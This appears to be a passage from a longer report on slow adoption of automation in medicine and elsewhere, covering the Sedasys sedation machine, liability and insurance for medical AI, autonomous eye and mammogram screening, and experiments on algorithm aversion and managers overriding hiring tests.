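American patients had two main choices of sedation. A nurse, directed by the gastroenterologist doing the examination, could give them midazolam (a sedative) and an opioid painkiller. Or an anaesthesiologist or specialist nurse could give them propofol, which works and wears off quickly. Propofol's label restricts it to people trained in general anaesthesia, because too much can stop a patient's breathing. Johnson & Johnson designed Sedasys so that nurses without that training could give propofol safely.

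The doctor chose a dose rate, and the machine calculated a first dose from the patient's weight and pumped it in over three minutes. It tracked blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. Every few minutes, a recorded voice and a vibrating handset prompted the patient to squeeze the handset. If the patient responded slowly or not at all, the machine blocked any increase in the dose rate. If blood oxygen fell, the machine supplied more oxygen, and if the problem got worse, it reduced or stopped the drug.

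The machine could lower the dose by itself but not raise it. A nurse could raise the rate, but then had to wait three minutes before raising it again. For a patient in sudden discomfort, the nurse could also press a button for a small extra dose, at most once every 90 seconds.

Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per procedure. Frank Tobe, who publishes *The Robot Report*, put an anaesthesiologist's usual charge at $600 to $2,000, so the machine appeared to save $400 to $1,850 each time.

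### The trial and its comparison group

The trial took place at eight American sites in 2007, and the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) gives its results. Researchers randomly assigned patients to Sedasys or to midazolam and an opioid from a nurse. These are the figures for colonoscopies, which made up nearly three-quarters of the procedures:

| | Sedasys | Midazolam and opioid |
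|---|---|---|
| Patients | 358 | 363 |
| Blood oxygen below 90% for over 15 seconds | 5% | 15% |
| Breathing stopped for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction (out of 100) | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| Patients' satisfaction (out of 100) | 92.5 | 90.5 |

The main outcome combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's oxygen level fell below 90%. A patient who spent 20 seconds at 85% would score 100 (5 points × 20 seconds). Sedasys patients averaged 17.8 and the other patients 98.8. In upper endoscopies, where the camera goes down the throat, Sedasys patients also scored better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

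Patients stopped breathing about equally often in both groups, so the better oxygen levels with the machine may be largely due to the extra oxygen it supplied automatically. Doctors and patients also knew which method was being used, which could have affected the satisfaction scores. NEJM Clinician reports higher satisfaction with the machine, but only the increase in doctors' scores was statistically significant.

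The bigger problem is that no patient in the trial received propofol from an anaesthesiologist. The price comparison used the anaesthesiologist, while the quality comparison used the nurse with midazolam:

| Alternative to Sedasys | Cost of using Sedasys instead | Quality of Sedasys |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse giving midazolam | $150 to $200 more, before savings from faster recovery | Better on several measures in the trial |
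| Anaesthesiologist giving propofol | $400 to $1,850 less | Not tested |

No hospital could get both advantages on the same patient. In the adoption condition, a hospital that used midazolam had a positive Q and a negative P, while one that used anaesthesiologists had a large P and an unknown Q.

The comparison group was reasonable in 2007, when most patients were given midazolam, but it became outdated while the company was seeking approval. *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny* (Ready, 2016) cites RAND Corporation reports that anaesthesia professionals attended about 14% of colonoscopies in 2003, more than 30% in 2009 and close to 50% in 2013.

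### The sedation that doctors and patients wanted

Patients under moderate sedation are drowsy but respond when spoken to, while those under deep sedation are hard to rouse. The FDA approved Sedasys only for minimal to moderate sedation. Randy Hickle, the anaesthesiologist who had the idea for the machine, told Becker's ASC Review when it launched that anaesthesiologists typically use propofol to produce deep sedation. HealthLeaders' *Anesthesia Meets Automation* (2015) reported that more patients and gastroenterologists were choosing deep sedation.

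The trial measured the depth of sedation but counted deep sedation as an error. Twelve of the 496 Sedasys patients were sedated more deeply than intended, compared with five of the 504 others, and the FDA treated these episodes as a safety problem. But many buyers were paying anaesthesiologists partly to provide deep sedation, and the trial did not measure its value to them.

Mahmoud and Mason write in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (2018) that Sedasys satisfied patients and clinicians more than standard care did, but also that it failed partly because it satisfied neither group. Both statements make sense if the first compares Sedasys with midazolam and the second compares it with deep sedation. Mahmoud and Mason also blame the failure on the machine's inability to raise the dose and on a dosing schedule too slow for quick upper endoscopies.

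Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, warned before the launch that doctors often need deep sedation to finish the procedure, and that the machine might even raise costs. Later evidence is against the first claim. AJMC (2021) describes failed sedation in routine endoscopy as extremely rare and argues for returning to sedation directed by the endoscopist. Deep sedation may also carry risks. Ready describes a study of more than 3 million colonoscopies in which patients with anaesthesia services had 13% more complications within 30 days. Patients weren't randomly assigned, so some of the difference may come from doctors calling in anaesthesiologists for riskier cases.

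Doctors and patients can still prefer anaesthesia they don't need. A patient may want to remember nothing, and a doctor may want to concentrate on the camera while somebody else watches the patient's breathing. But we can't conclude that the anaesthesia was worth $2,000 to them, because insurers often paid for it and some endoscopists profited from it.

### Opposition and approval terms

Anaesthesiologists lobbied against Sedasys for years. The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected that there was too little safety data and that the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in 2009 to approve the machine with conditions, but the FDA rejected it the following year, and the society supported the decision.

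The lobbying may have influenced the FDA, but the agency also had its own concerns about the episodes of deep sedation and about the company's proposed training for nurses, which nobody had tested in a clinical study. Anaesthesiologists were also divided. Besides Hickle, the Stanford anaesthesiologist Steven Shafer chaired the panel that guided the machine's development, according to KevinMD (2013). Once approval looked likely, the profession's leaders stopped opposing the machine outright and pushed for restrictive guidelines instead.

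The FDA approved Sedasys on a condition acceptable to anaesthesiologists, that hospitals use it only when an anaesthesia professional was on site to respond to emergencies. The FDA also limited it to relatively healthy adults having a colonoscopy or upper endoscopy, and required special training for whoever gave the sedation.

A rough calculation suggests that the on-site rule reduced the saving but did not remove it. The Americus Times-Recorder gives anaesthesiologists' median salary as $277,000, or about $1,100 per working day. ProMedica Toledo, the hospital in its report, did 15 procedures a day in each colonoscopy suite. An anaesthesiologist who stood by for a single suite all day would add about $75 to each procedure, and one covering four suites would add less than $20. Even with $75 on top of a $200 machine fee, Sedasys would have been more than $300 cheaper than the lowest anaesthesiologist's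 fee. The rule would have mattered much more to a small clinic with no anaesthesia staff, which could not use the machine without hiring somebody.

Many hospitals would have had to pay for Sedasys while somebody else got the savings. Patients and insurers paid the anaesthesia fees, but hospitals had to buy the machine's supplies from its maker. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who ran anaesthesia services at the University of Chicago's hospital, told Ready he wasn't sure the savings would cover the cost of the disposable pads and drug cassettes. By contrast, clinics adopted computer-aided mammography, which barely helped, when Medicare paid them extra to use it.

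NCSES's *Case study*, a US government summary of the failure, gives "no market demand" as the root cause. The reasons it lists are that the society opposed the machine, that it was allowed for only a few procedures, and that it could only lower the dose. The last two are limits on what sellers were allowed to offer, and they don't show that nobody wanted cheaper sedation.

The recall is a weaker explanation. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, which reproduces FDA data, dates it to May 2015 and puts it in Class 1, the most serious category. Some users had cleaned the machines with methods that weren't in the instructions, and the plastic of the control unit had degraded. The company's letter told customers to circulate and post the warning and confirm that they had received it. Sales were already slow before the recall, and one more hospital had joined the original four by July, according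 to AORN's *The Next-Generation Anesthesia Machines*. The company told Ready that safety had nothing to do with the withdrawal.

### The hospitals that bought it

The best field evidence is *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017). It compared 2,677 colonoscopies with Sedasys at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle against 2,286 from the previous year, when patients had midazolam and fentanyl. Average recovery time fell from 45.6 minutes to 31, and the share of patients who arrived in the recovery room awake rose from 49% to 83%. Doctors completed almost 99% of the examinations with either method. Only four Sedasys patients were markedly agitated or uncomfortable because they had too little sedation. Two Sedasys patients needed brief breathing support through a mask, and in one of those cases the doctor called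 an anaesthesiologist, who did not have to intervene.

Several of the researchers had been consultants for the manufacturer, and they had no complication records for the earlier patients. *The First US Clinical Experience With Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation* (Lin, Kozarek and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study at the same hospital, compared 244 Sedasys patients with patients who had midazolam over the same period. It found greater satisfaction with Sedasys among both doctors and patients for colonoscopies, but little improvement for upper endoscopies.

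At Toledo, most recovery beds were empty after the switch, and the hospital hoped to add two or three procedures a day to each suite. But the machine needed a lot of attention. During one colonoscopy, its alarm repeatedly went off over a patient's oxygen level, although her readings were fine, and each time a nurse had to tell her to take a deep breath. Someone with more training might have ignored the dip.

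Both hospitals had mostly been using midazolam for these patients, so Sedasys gave them a better drug but did not save them an anaesthesiologist's fee. Virginia Mason cut recovery-room overtime by 32%, saving over $14,000 a month. It was doing roughly 300 procedures a month with the machines, so it saved a little under $50 per procedure, much less than the usual charge of $150 to $200. Faster recovery also let it treat more patients, which could have made up the difference, but a manager would have had to count on that extra business to justify the purchase.

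### Applying the four tests

Depth of sedation remains the best explanation for why hospitals that already used anaesthesiologists didn't switch to Sedasys, but the evidence is mostly doctors' opinions and the growing use of anaesthesia. The trial and the Virginia Mason studies compared Sedasys only with midazolam. To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare it with propofol given by an anaesthesiologist in ordinary practice, and ask doctors and patients which they preferred.

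If the FDA had lifted the on-site rule and sales had jumped, that would have shown the rule was holding hospitals back. But the company withdrew the machine before any hospital could buy it without the rule. The FDA had ordered two follow-up studies, of 866 and 7,430 patients, to help it decide whether to drop the requirement. It would have kept it if staff failed to respond to even one alarm in the smaller study, or if anaesthesia professionals had to rescue two patients in the larger one. Canada and the European Union approved Sedasys in May 2010, according to Ethicon Endo-Surgery (2010), the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary behind it. Those approvals don't show how well the machine sold under other rules, but sales figures from there might.

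Distrust did fade at Virginia Mason, where nurses were anxious about the machine at first and later became its strongest supporters. After the withdrawal, the hospital copied the method with ordinary infusion pumps and had treated more than 200 patients that way by the time Lin and colleagues reported their results. People who had used computer-controlled sedation wanted to keep it, which would be surprising if it had a hidden fault serious enough to put off every buyer. But this hospital had chosen to try the machine, so its staff's enthusiasm is weak evidence about hospitals that hadn't.

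Reorganising the work doesn't seem to have been a large obstacle either. Virginia Mason went from two machines to seven in about three months, and most staff were comfortable using them for colonoscopies by the end of the second month. We cannot know whether new clinics would have adopted the machine faster than old ones, because it was on sale for only about seventeen months and the on-site rule excluded clinics without anaesthesia staff.

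The small number of users also reflects the seller's choices. The FDA's panel had asked for a controlled launch, and Johnson & Johnson introduced the machine cautiously. According to Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, the company dropped Sedasys a month after announcing about 3,000 job cuts in its medical-device business, to concentrate on products with better growth prospects. Apfelbaum called the uptake "extraordinarily slow", but his own hospital was about to start using the machine, and its gastroenterologists and nurses had already trained on it, when the company took it off the market.

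## How much do liability and licensing hold machines back?

Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys before anybody could see how it would sell without the rule that an anaesthesia professional be on site. Other machines allow a better test, because regulators have let some software report medical images that no doctor reads, and one maker has agreed to pay for its product's mistakes. If the law was holding buyers back, they should have started buying these products.

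### Who pays when nobody checked?

When a doctor signs a result, the doctor or the hospital is liable for it. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying this is still true in most American states when the doctor has used an AI tool. If nobody signs, a patient can sue the clinic that used the machine or the company that made it, and whichever loses will expect its insurer to pay.

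Doctors, hospitals and AI companies would each like someone else to pay when AI harms patients. Anderson describes a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who is responsible for software that acts on its own. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' group, published a framework in October that splits responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the framework also targets the clauses in software contracts that determine who reimburses whom. In November the association asked Congress and the states for laws to protect doctors when AI products injure patients, according to *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

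Insurers worry more about many machine errors happening at once than about how often a machine errs. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It should expect about 100 claims a year, and nearly always between 70 and 130, so $130 million will almost always cover them. Suppose instead that all 10,000 clinics use the same software, which has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that injures one patient at every clinic. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. If keeping $10 billion available costs 5% a year, the insurer has to charge each clinic $50,000 a year for that, on top of $10,000 for expected claims.

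Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, made the same point to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. He said insurers could absorb one $400 million loss, but not a thousand or more linked claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. The liability term in the adoption condition (the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by its cost) is therefore too low for a widely used machine, because it leaves out what insurers charge for the risk of many linked claims at once.

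### What insurers now exclude

Until this year, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they covered its mistakes by default. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy wording issued optional clauses that remove this cover. The broadest excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Two narrower clauses apply to advertising claims and finished products.

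Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use these clauses or their own versions by April, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by midyear. Because this counts records rather than customers, it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. Insurers also don't always use the exclusions they file. AIG had earlier told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its proposed exclusions immediately, Tom's Hardware reports. Most insurers were still silent on AI in September, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) warns that this could lead to disputed claims.

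Businesses that do lose cover can't easily replace it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) finds no product from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer that fills the gap.

These clauses may not apply to much of the software in this report, because they define generative AI as a trained system able to create "content or responses". A chatbot that answers customers clearly fits that definition. A program that only sorts mammograms into normal and suspicious probably doesn't, though a lawyer could argue that "normal" is a response.

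Medical malpractice insurers have been more lenient, provided a doctor is involved. The Doctors Company, an American insurer, had no AI exclusion in October 2025 and told Medical Economics (2025) that it would still defend a doctor if AI had played a part in a claim. In Britain, Medical Protection's *New position* (2025) offers members help with cases involving AI as long as a human makes the final decision. It excludes "fully autonomous" systems and claims arising from software defects. A doctor who relies on this cover and lets a machine report scans alone is therefore not covered for its mistakes, however rare.

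### Why somebody has to sign

Regulators make much the same distinction. For assistive software, the FDA can count on a licensed doctor to read the image and catch errors. Mousa explains that the makers of autonomous software must also show that it will reject images it can't handle, such as a blurred scan or one from an unfamiliar machine. The reason is similar to the insurers' worry that, once nobody is reading the images, a hidden fault can harm many patients before anyone notices.

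A company that wants to start selling soon has good reason to market its machine as an aid to doctors. The regulator asks for less, the doctor's insurer will pay for the doctor's mistakes, and the hospital can keep billing for a doctor's reading. But someone must then check every result, which wipes out most of the hospital's saving. The machine could be as good as the doctor, or better, and still be easier to sell this way.

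### How jurors judge the doctor who signs

Lawyers once expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI advice, at least when it departed from normal practice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read about a doctor who consulted an AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every case. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

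Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. In Germany they asked doctors as well as the public, because courts there rely on medical experts instead of juries.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
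|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published figure for German doctors who accepted the unusual dose is 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

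In 2020, Americans judged a doctor who gave five times the normal dose on a computer's advice less harshly than one who ignored that advice and gave the normal dose. By 2023 that difference had almost disappeared. Every group judged the doctor who overruled advice to give standard care most harshly, but among Americans this penalty also shrank, from 1.9 points to 0.7. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the pattern held, but an effect that fell by more than half in three years is an unreliable guide to what juries will think in 2030.

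A missed diagnosis is closer to what radiologists fear. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had overlooked something. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the story didn't mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was 50% when AI had missed the bleed too, and a third when participants were also told how often the software's all-clears were wrong. When AI had found the bleed and the radiologist hadn't, nearly 75% sided with the patient.

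Despite these figures, a rough calculation suggests that using the software would reduce a radiologist's legal losses. Suppose she would miss 20 brain bleeds without AI, and every miss went to a jury. At the 56% rate, she would lose about 11 cases. Now suppose she uses software that flags 16 of the 20 bleeds, and she acts on 12 of the flags. She would lose about three cases over the four flags she dismissed and two over the four bleeds the software also missed, for a total of five. The software would make her legal position worse only if she dismissed more than 12 of the 16 correct flags.

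The jurors' attitude does affect how the radiologist works. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a 2026 study of 282 mock jurors who considered the same kind of case. Nearly 75% blamed a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. Only 53% did if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The legally safest way to use the software is therefore to read everything twice, which takes longer than working without it. Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, adds that radiologists have a strong incentive to go along with a flag they doubt, which leads to extra tests for patients.

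All these experiments used invented cases, and none tested whether a jury would blame a hospital for letting a machine work alone. Tobia and colleagues also say their results can't show whether a hospital should install an AI system. The experiments do weaken the idea that fear of juries keeps doctors from following software they already have.

### An eye test that came with indemnity

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is the system with the fewest legal obstacles. It examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can lead to blindness. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. In a trial of 900 patients, it caught 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. It identifies who should see a specialist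 but doesn't give a final diagnosis.

The manufacturer takes on, by contract, the liability that would otherwise fall on the clinic. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes the removal of other obstacles. The American Diabetes Association backed autonomous AI for this eye exam in its 2020 standards of care, and the body that grades American health plans began counting it towards their eye-test scores. In 2021 the test got its own billing code, 92229, so clinics could charge insurers for it.

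*Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a review, cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had any AI-based screening from 2019 to 2023. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed its system, but some may rarely use it.

The analysis began two years before the billing code existed and ran through the pandemic, so use may have been rising quickly by the end. Still, most clinics didn't use the machine, even though it was licensed, its maker was willing to pay for its mistakes, and clinics could get paid for using it.

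The test also seems to be of some use. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which it raised the share of young people with diabetes who had their eyes examined and who went on to a specialist when they needed one. The manufacturer was one of the institutions behind the trial. According to the review, patients screened by AI were also more likely to be found to have the disease, which could mean that the machine finds cases others miss or that clinics use it on sicker patients.

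The remaining obstacle is mostly switching cost. A family doctor's clinic has to buy a special camera, train somebody to use it and fit the test into a visit. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs $20,000 and the equipment lasts five years. A clinic that tests 200 diabetic patients a year would pay $20 a test, while one that tests 20 would pay $200. Indemnity doesn't reduce these costs. A cautious clinic might also wonder whether the company could honor its promise, since one fault repeated at 1,000 clinics could bankrupt it.

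### Normal mammograms without a radiologist

Europe has just removed a bigger obstacle. Vara (2026), the Berlin company whose software the German screening study used, announced on 2 September 2026 that it had won European certification to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still has to read all the remaining examinations. The certificate covers only organised screening programmes, not women who already have symptoms.

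In a post about the certification, Vara says the obstacle "had little to do with the performance of the algorithms". Software that does well in a study can get worse when a clinic changes its X-ray machines or a programme starts inviting younger women, and European law requires continuous human oversight of high-risk AI. In response, Vara added a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rates, and hands all the reading back to radiologists if the numbers drift outside set limits.

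The German study is weaker evidence for the machine working alone than its size suggests, because it tested radiologists working with the software's help, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. Radiologists in that study found 20 cancers in examinations the software had tagged as normal, which nobody would have looked at under the new arrangement. RT Medical, a vendor's site, notes that nobody has yet published a study of the software working alone in live use, and that certification settles whether the device is safe enough to sell but not who is liable for a cancer it misses.

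Screening programmes can now buy the machine, but each country's guidelines have to allow it first. The company itself says programmes won't adopt it "tomorrow". We can therefore learn nothing about the machine from three months of slow uptake.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance, so an insurer was evidently willing to set a price for covering this kind of work. Medical Protection, by contrast, won't cover fully autonomous systems at all. According to Tanner, Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability and that more technology companies might come to accept part of the risk.

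A state could also lift the requirement for a doctor in stages. Suppose a doctor approves each of an AI's first 100 prescriptions before it goes out, reviews the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample. Checking would decrease as evidence builds up, though 500 cases is not much evidence. If the doctors find no serious mistakes in the first 100, the true rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If they find none in all 500, it could still be about 0.6%. That seems fine for acne cream, where a mistake usually means a rash, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 200.

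### Does the law block good machines or price their faults?

Some of these rules look like plain obstruction. Medical Protection's exclusion applies to any fully autonomous system, whether it errs once in a hundred cases or once in a million, whereas a premium would fall as the system improved. It is also much easier to sue over a machine's mistake than over a lack of care. A woman whose cancer the software missed can sue, but a diabetic who loses his sight because no clinic nearby offered an eye test usually has nobody to sue.

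But the cost of liability can also reflect a quality that benchmarks leave out. Suppose two machines each make 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases. One spreads them evenly over the year and across hospitals, while the other makes them all in a single week after a scanner update. They get the same benchmark score, but a hospital would much prefer the first, and an insurer would charge less to cover it. Vara's account of its certification supports this reading, since the company says it lacked a way to notice when its software had stopped working well. Part of what looks like liability in the adoption condition is therefore an unmeasured quality.

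I think liability and licensing both hold machines back, but they better explain why a person signs the result than why a clinic doesn't buy the machine. The best evidence for this is the eye test, which is only one product.

A change in the law would help show whether liability had been blocking good machines or had fairly reflected the risk of unreliable ones, but a rise in use alone wouldn't settle the question. If the AMA got its legal shield, doctors might well use more AI whether or not it was reliable, because somebody else would be paying for its mistakes. Claims and premiums would be better evidence. If the law had been blocking good machines, use should rise, claims per patient should stay at or below the level for doctors, and insurers should lower premiums as the record grew. If liability had fairly reflected the risk, claims should arrive in clusters, and whoever had taken on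 that risk would raise its charges, restrict the machine or pull out. If use barely moved, as with the eye test, buyers had some other reason to refuse.

England already comes close to this experiment. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, confirms that its schemes cover care that involves AI, although the manufacturer may be liable if the software malfunctions. English doctors therefore have less to fear from using AI than most doctors do. The health service still pays for mistakes out of public money, but it would also save public money if scans were read faster. Yet England's breast-screening programme has only just begun a three-year trial of AI, so fear of being sued is unlikely to be the main thing slowing adoption.

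## Do professionals and customers turn down machines that would serve them better?

Volunteers in psychology experiments can't be sued for trusting a computer, so experiments can help separate distrust from fear of liability. In several experiments, people staked a cash bonus on a human forecaster after seeing a formula do better. Choosing human judgement over an algorithm known to be more accurate is called *algorithm aversion*. If hospitals and shoppers behave the same way, part of the adoption gap is a mistake, like Insurer C's, and buyers would benefit from being talked out of it.

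### Experts against formulas

The evidence that formulas predict better than experts is older than electronic computers. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors each of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois had, and used the total to predict who would fail on parole. Three prison psychiatrists judged the same cases. They were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believe this was the first such comparison. By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the subject in a book, there were about 20 comparisons, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the expert.

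Grove later collected 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, from medical diagnoses to bankruptcies. He counted only substantial gaps, such as 60% correct against 50%, as wins. Formulas won in 64 studies, experts won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. In most studies the experts had all the information the formula used and more. The experts' experience made little difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

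Professionals mostly continued to work without algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists, of whom only 31% used algorithms to make predictions.

The tallies are strong evidence that distrusting formulas is a mistake, but they cover less of the expert's job than they seem to. One of the older studies compared psychiatrists with a 30-item scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. When the published results are weighted by the number of patients, the scale was right in about 81% of cases and the psychiatrists in 45%. But somebody first had to examine each patient and rate such things as the patient's "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. The scale replaced only the last step, in which the psychiatrist put the observations together, so a hospital that adopted it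 would have made better predictions but still needed its psychiatrists.

### Watching the machine make a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on why people avoid formulas. In the first, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each past applicant and predicted, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well that student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

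The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how each turned out. The second made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, the third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

People who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it, even though its predictions were off by 22 points on average and people's own by 27. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of results, and they were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them saw it do better. Even those who saw it do better were less likely to choose it than people who had seen no results, though in one experiment that difference could have been chance.

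Seeing mistakes lowered people's confidence in the model much more than in themselves. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 in the group that had seen nothing and 2.5 in the group that had watched the model make predictions. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger, made no clear difference to people's confidence in themselves. The pattern also held when people chose between the model and a stranger's predictions, although they seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Professionals whose own work is at stake, like the anaesthesiologists who opposed Sedasys, may therefore be harder to persuade than their customers.

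In the first experiment, the average person would have earned $1.78 using the model's predictions and $1.38 using their own, so the wrong choice cost only 40 cents. The participants were mostly students with no experience of admissions, and a doctor who could lose a patient might think harder about the choice.

Other experiments show that the result does not always hold. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that the effect disappears as the error people see the AI make gets smaller. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference, with people giving more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This is compatible with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues, because most of their participants also chose the model when they had not yet seen it perform. People seem to expect a lot from a machine at first and to react badly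 when they see it make mistakes.

This complicates one test for distinguishing between explanations of slow adoption, because the volunteers dropped the model after a fair trial in which it beat them. People who drop a machine after a fair trial may have found a fault the benchmark missed, but we learn little from their decision unless we also know whether they did better without it.

### A little control

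In the 2016 follow-up, people predicted high-school students' results on a maths test and could use a model that they were told was off by 17.5 points on average. Of those who had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, only 32% chose the model. Of those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 points, 76% chose it.

A second experiment with 816 people shrank the permitted adjustment:

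| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 points | 68% |
| 5 points | 71% |
| 10 points | 71% |

A two-point adjustment is tiny compared with the model's typical error of 17.5 points. Anyone who thought she knew better than the model would want much more room than that, so most of the people who chose the model because they could adjust it can't have been protecting valuable knowledge of their own. Those allowed to adjust by 10 points moved the forecast by only 5 on average. People who could adjust the forecasts were more likely to use the model, so their forecasts were more accurate and they earned more.

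Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people predicting how many bicycles a city would rent out in a given hour. Letting people adjust the forecast again made them more willing to use it. Showing them charts of how the model worked had a smaller effect that could have been chance, which gives little support to the common view that professionals would accept AI if it came with explanations. Some adjustments did improve on the model's forecasts, as 68 people beat the model and all but one of them had seen its forecasts.

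### Do people who overrule the machine know something?

Meehl gave a famous example of when to ignore a formula. If a formula predicts, accurately on average, who will go to the cinema tonight, it still makes sense to overrule it for someone you know has just broken a leg. A professional who overrides a machine is in effect claiming to have similarly relevant information that the machine lacks, and that claim can be checked only by finding out what happened next.

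In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was the firms' main problem, since half the workers left within about 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Because sites started using the test at different times, the researchers could compare sites that had it with sites that did not yet. The test lengthened the time workers stayed by about 25%.

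The researchers then counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. Six greens were passed over for that yellow, which makes six exceptions out of a possible 50, or 12%. The average across the firms was 22%. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, although they should have ended up with better workers if they made exceptions because they had spotted something in the interview. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average (roughly 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed about 6% less time.

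Some managers may have faced weaker green applicants, so the researchers also looked at greens and yellows who were passed over at first but hired by the same firm later. These people stayed 12 to 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. Managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output, because workers at the firms that recorded output were no more productive under managers who made many exceptions.

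The data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants turned her down looks the same as one who ignored them. The result held among groups with more than enough green applicants. It may not hold for skilled jobs, where an interview might reveal more, or for managers who have to work with the people they hire.

Bail is a harder test because the stakes are higher. Judges in one large American city see a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and a recommendation to release or detain. They often override the recommendation. The law lets them consider only that risk, so in principle they have no unmeasured quality to protect.

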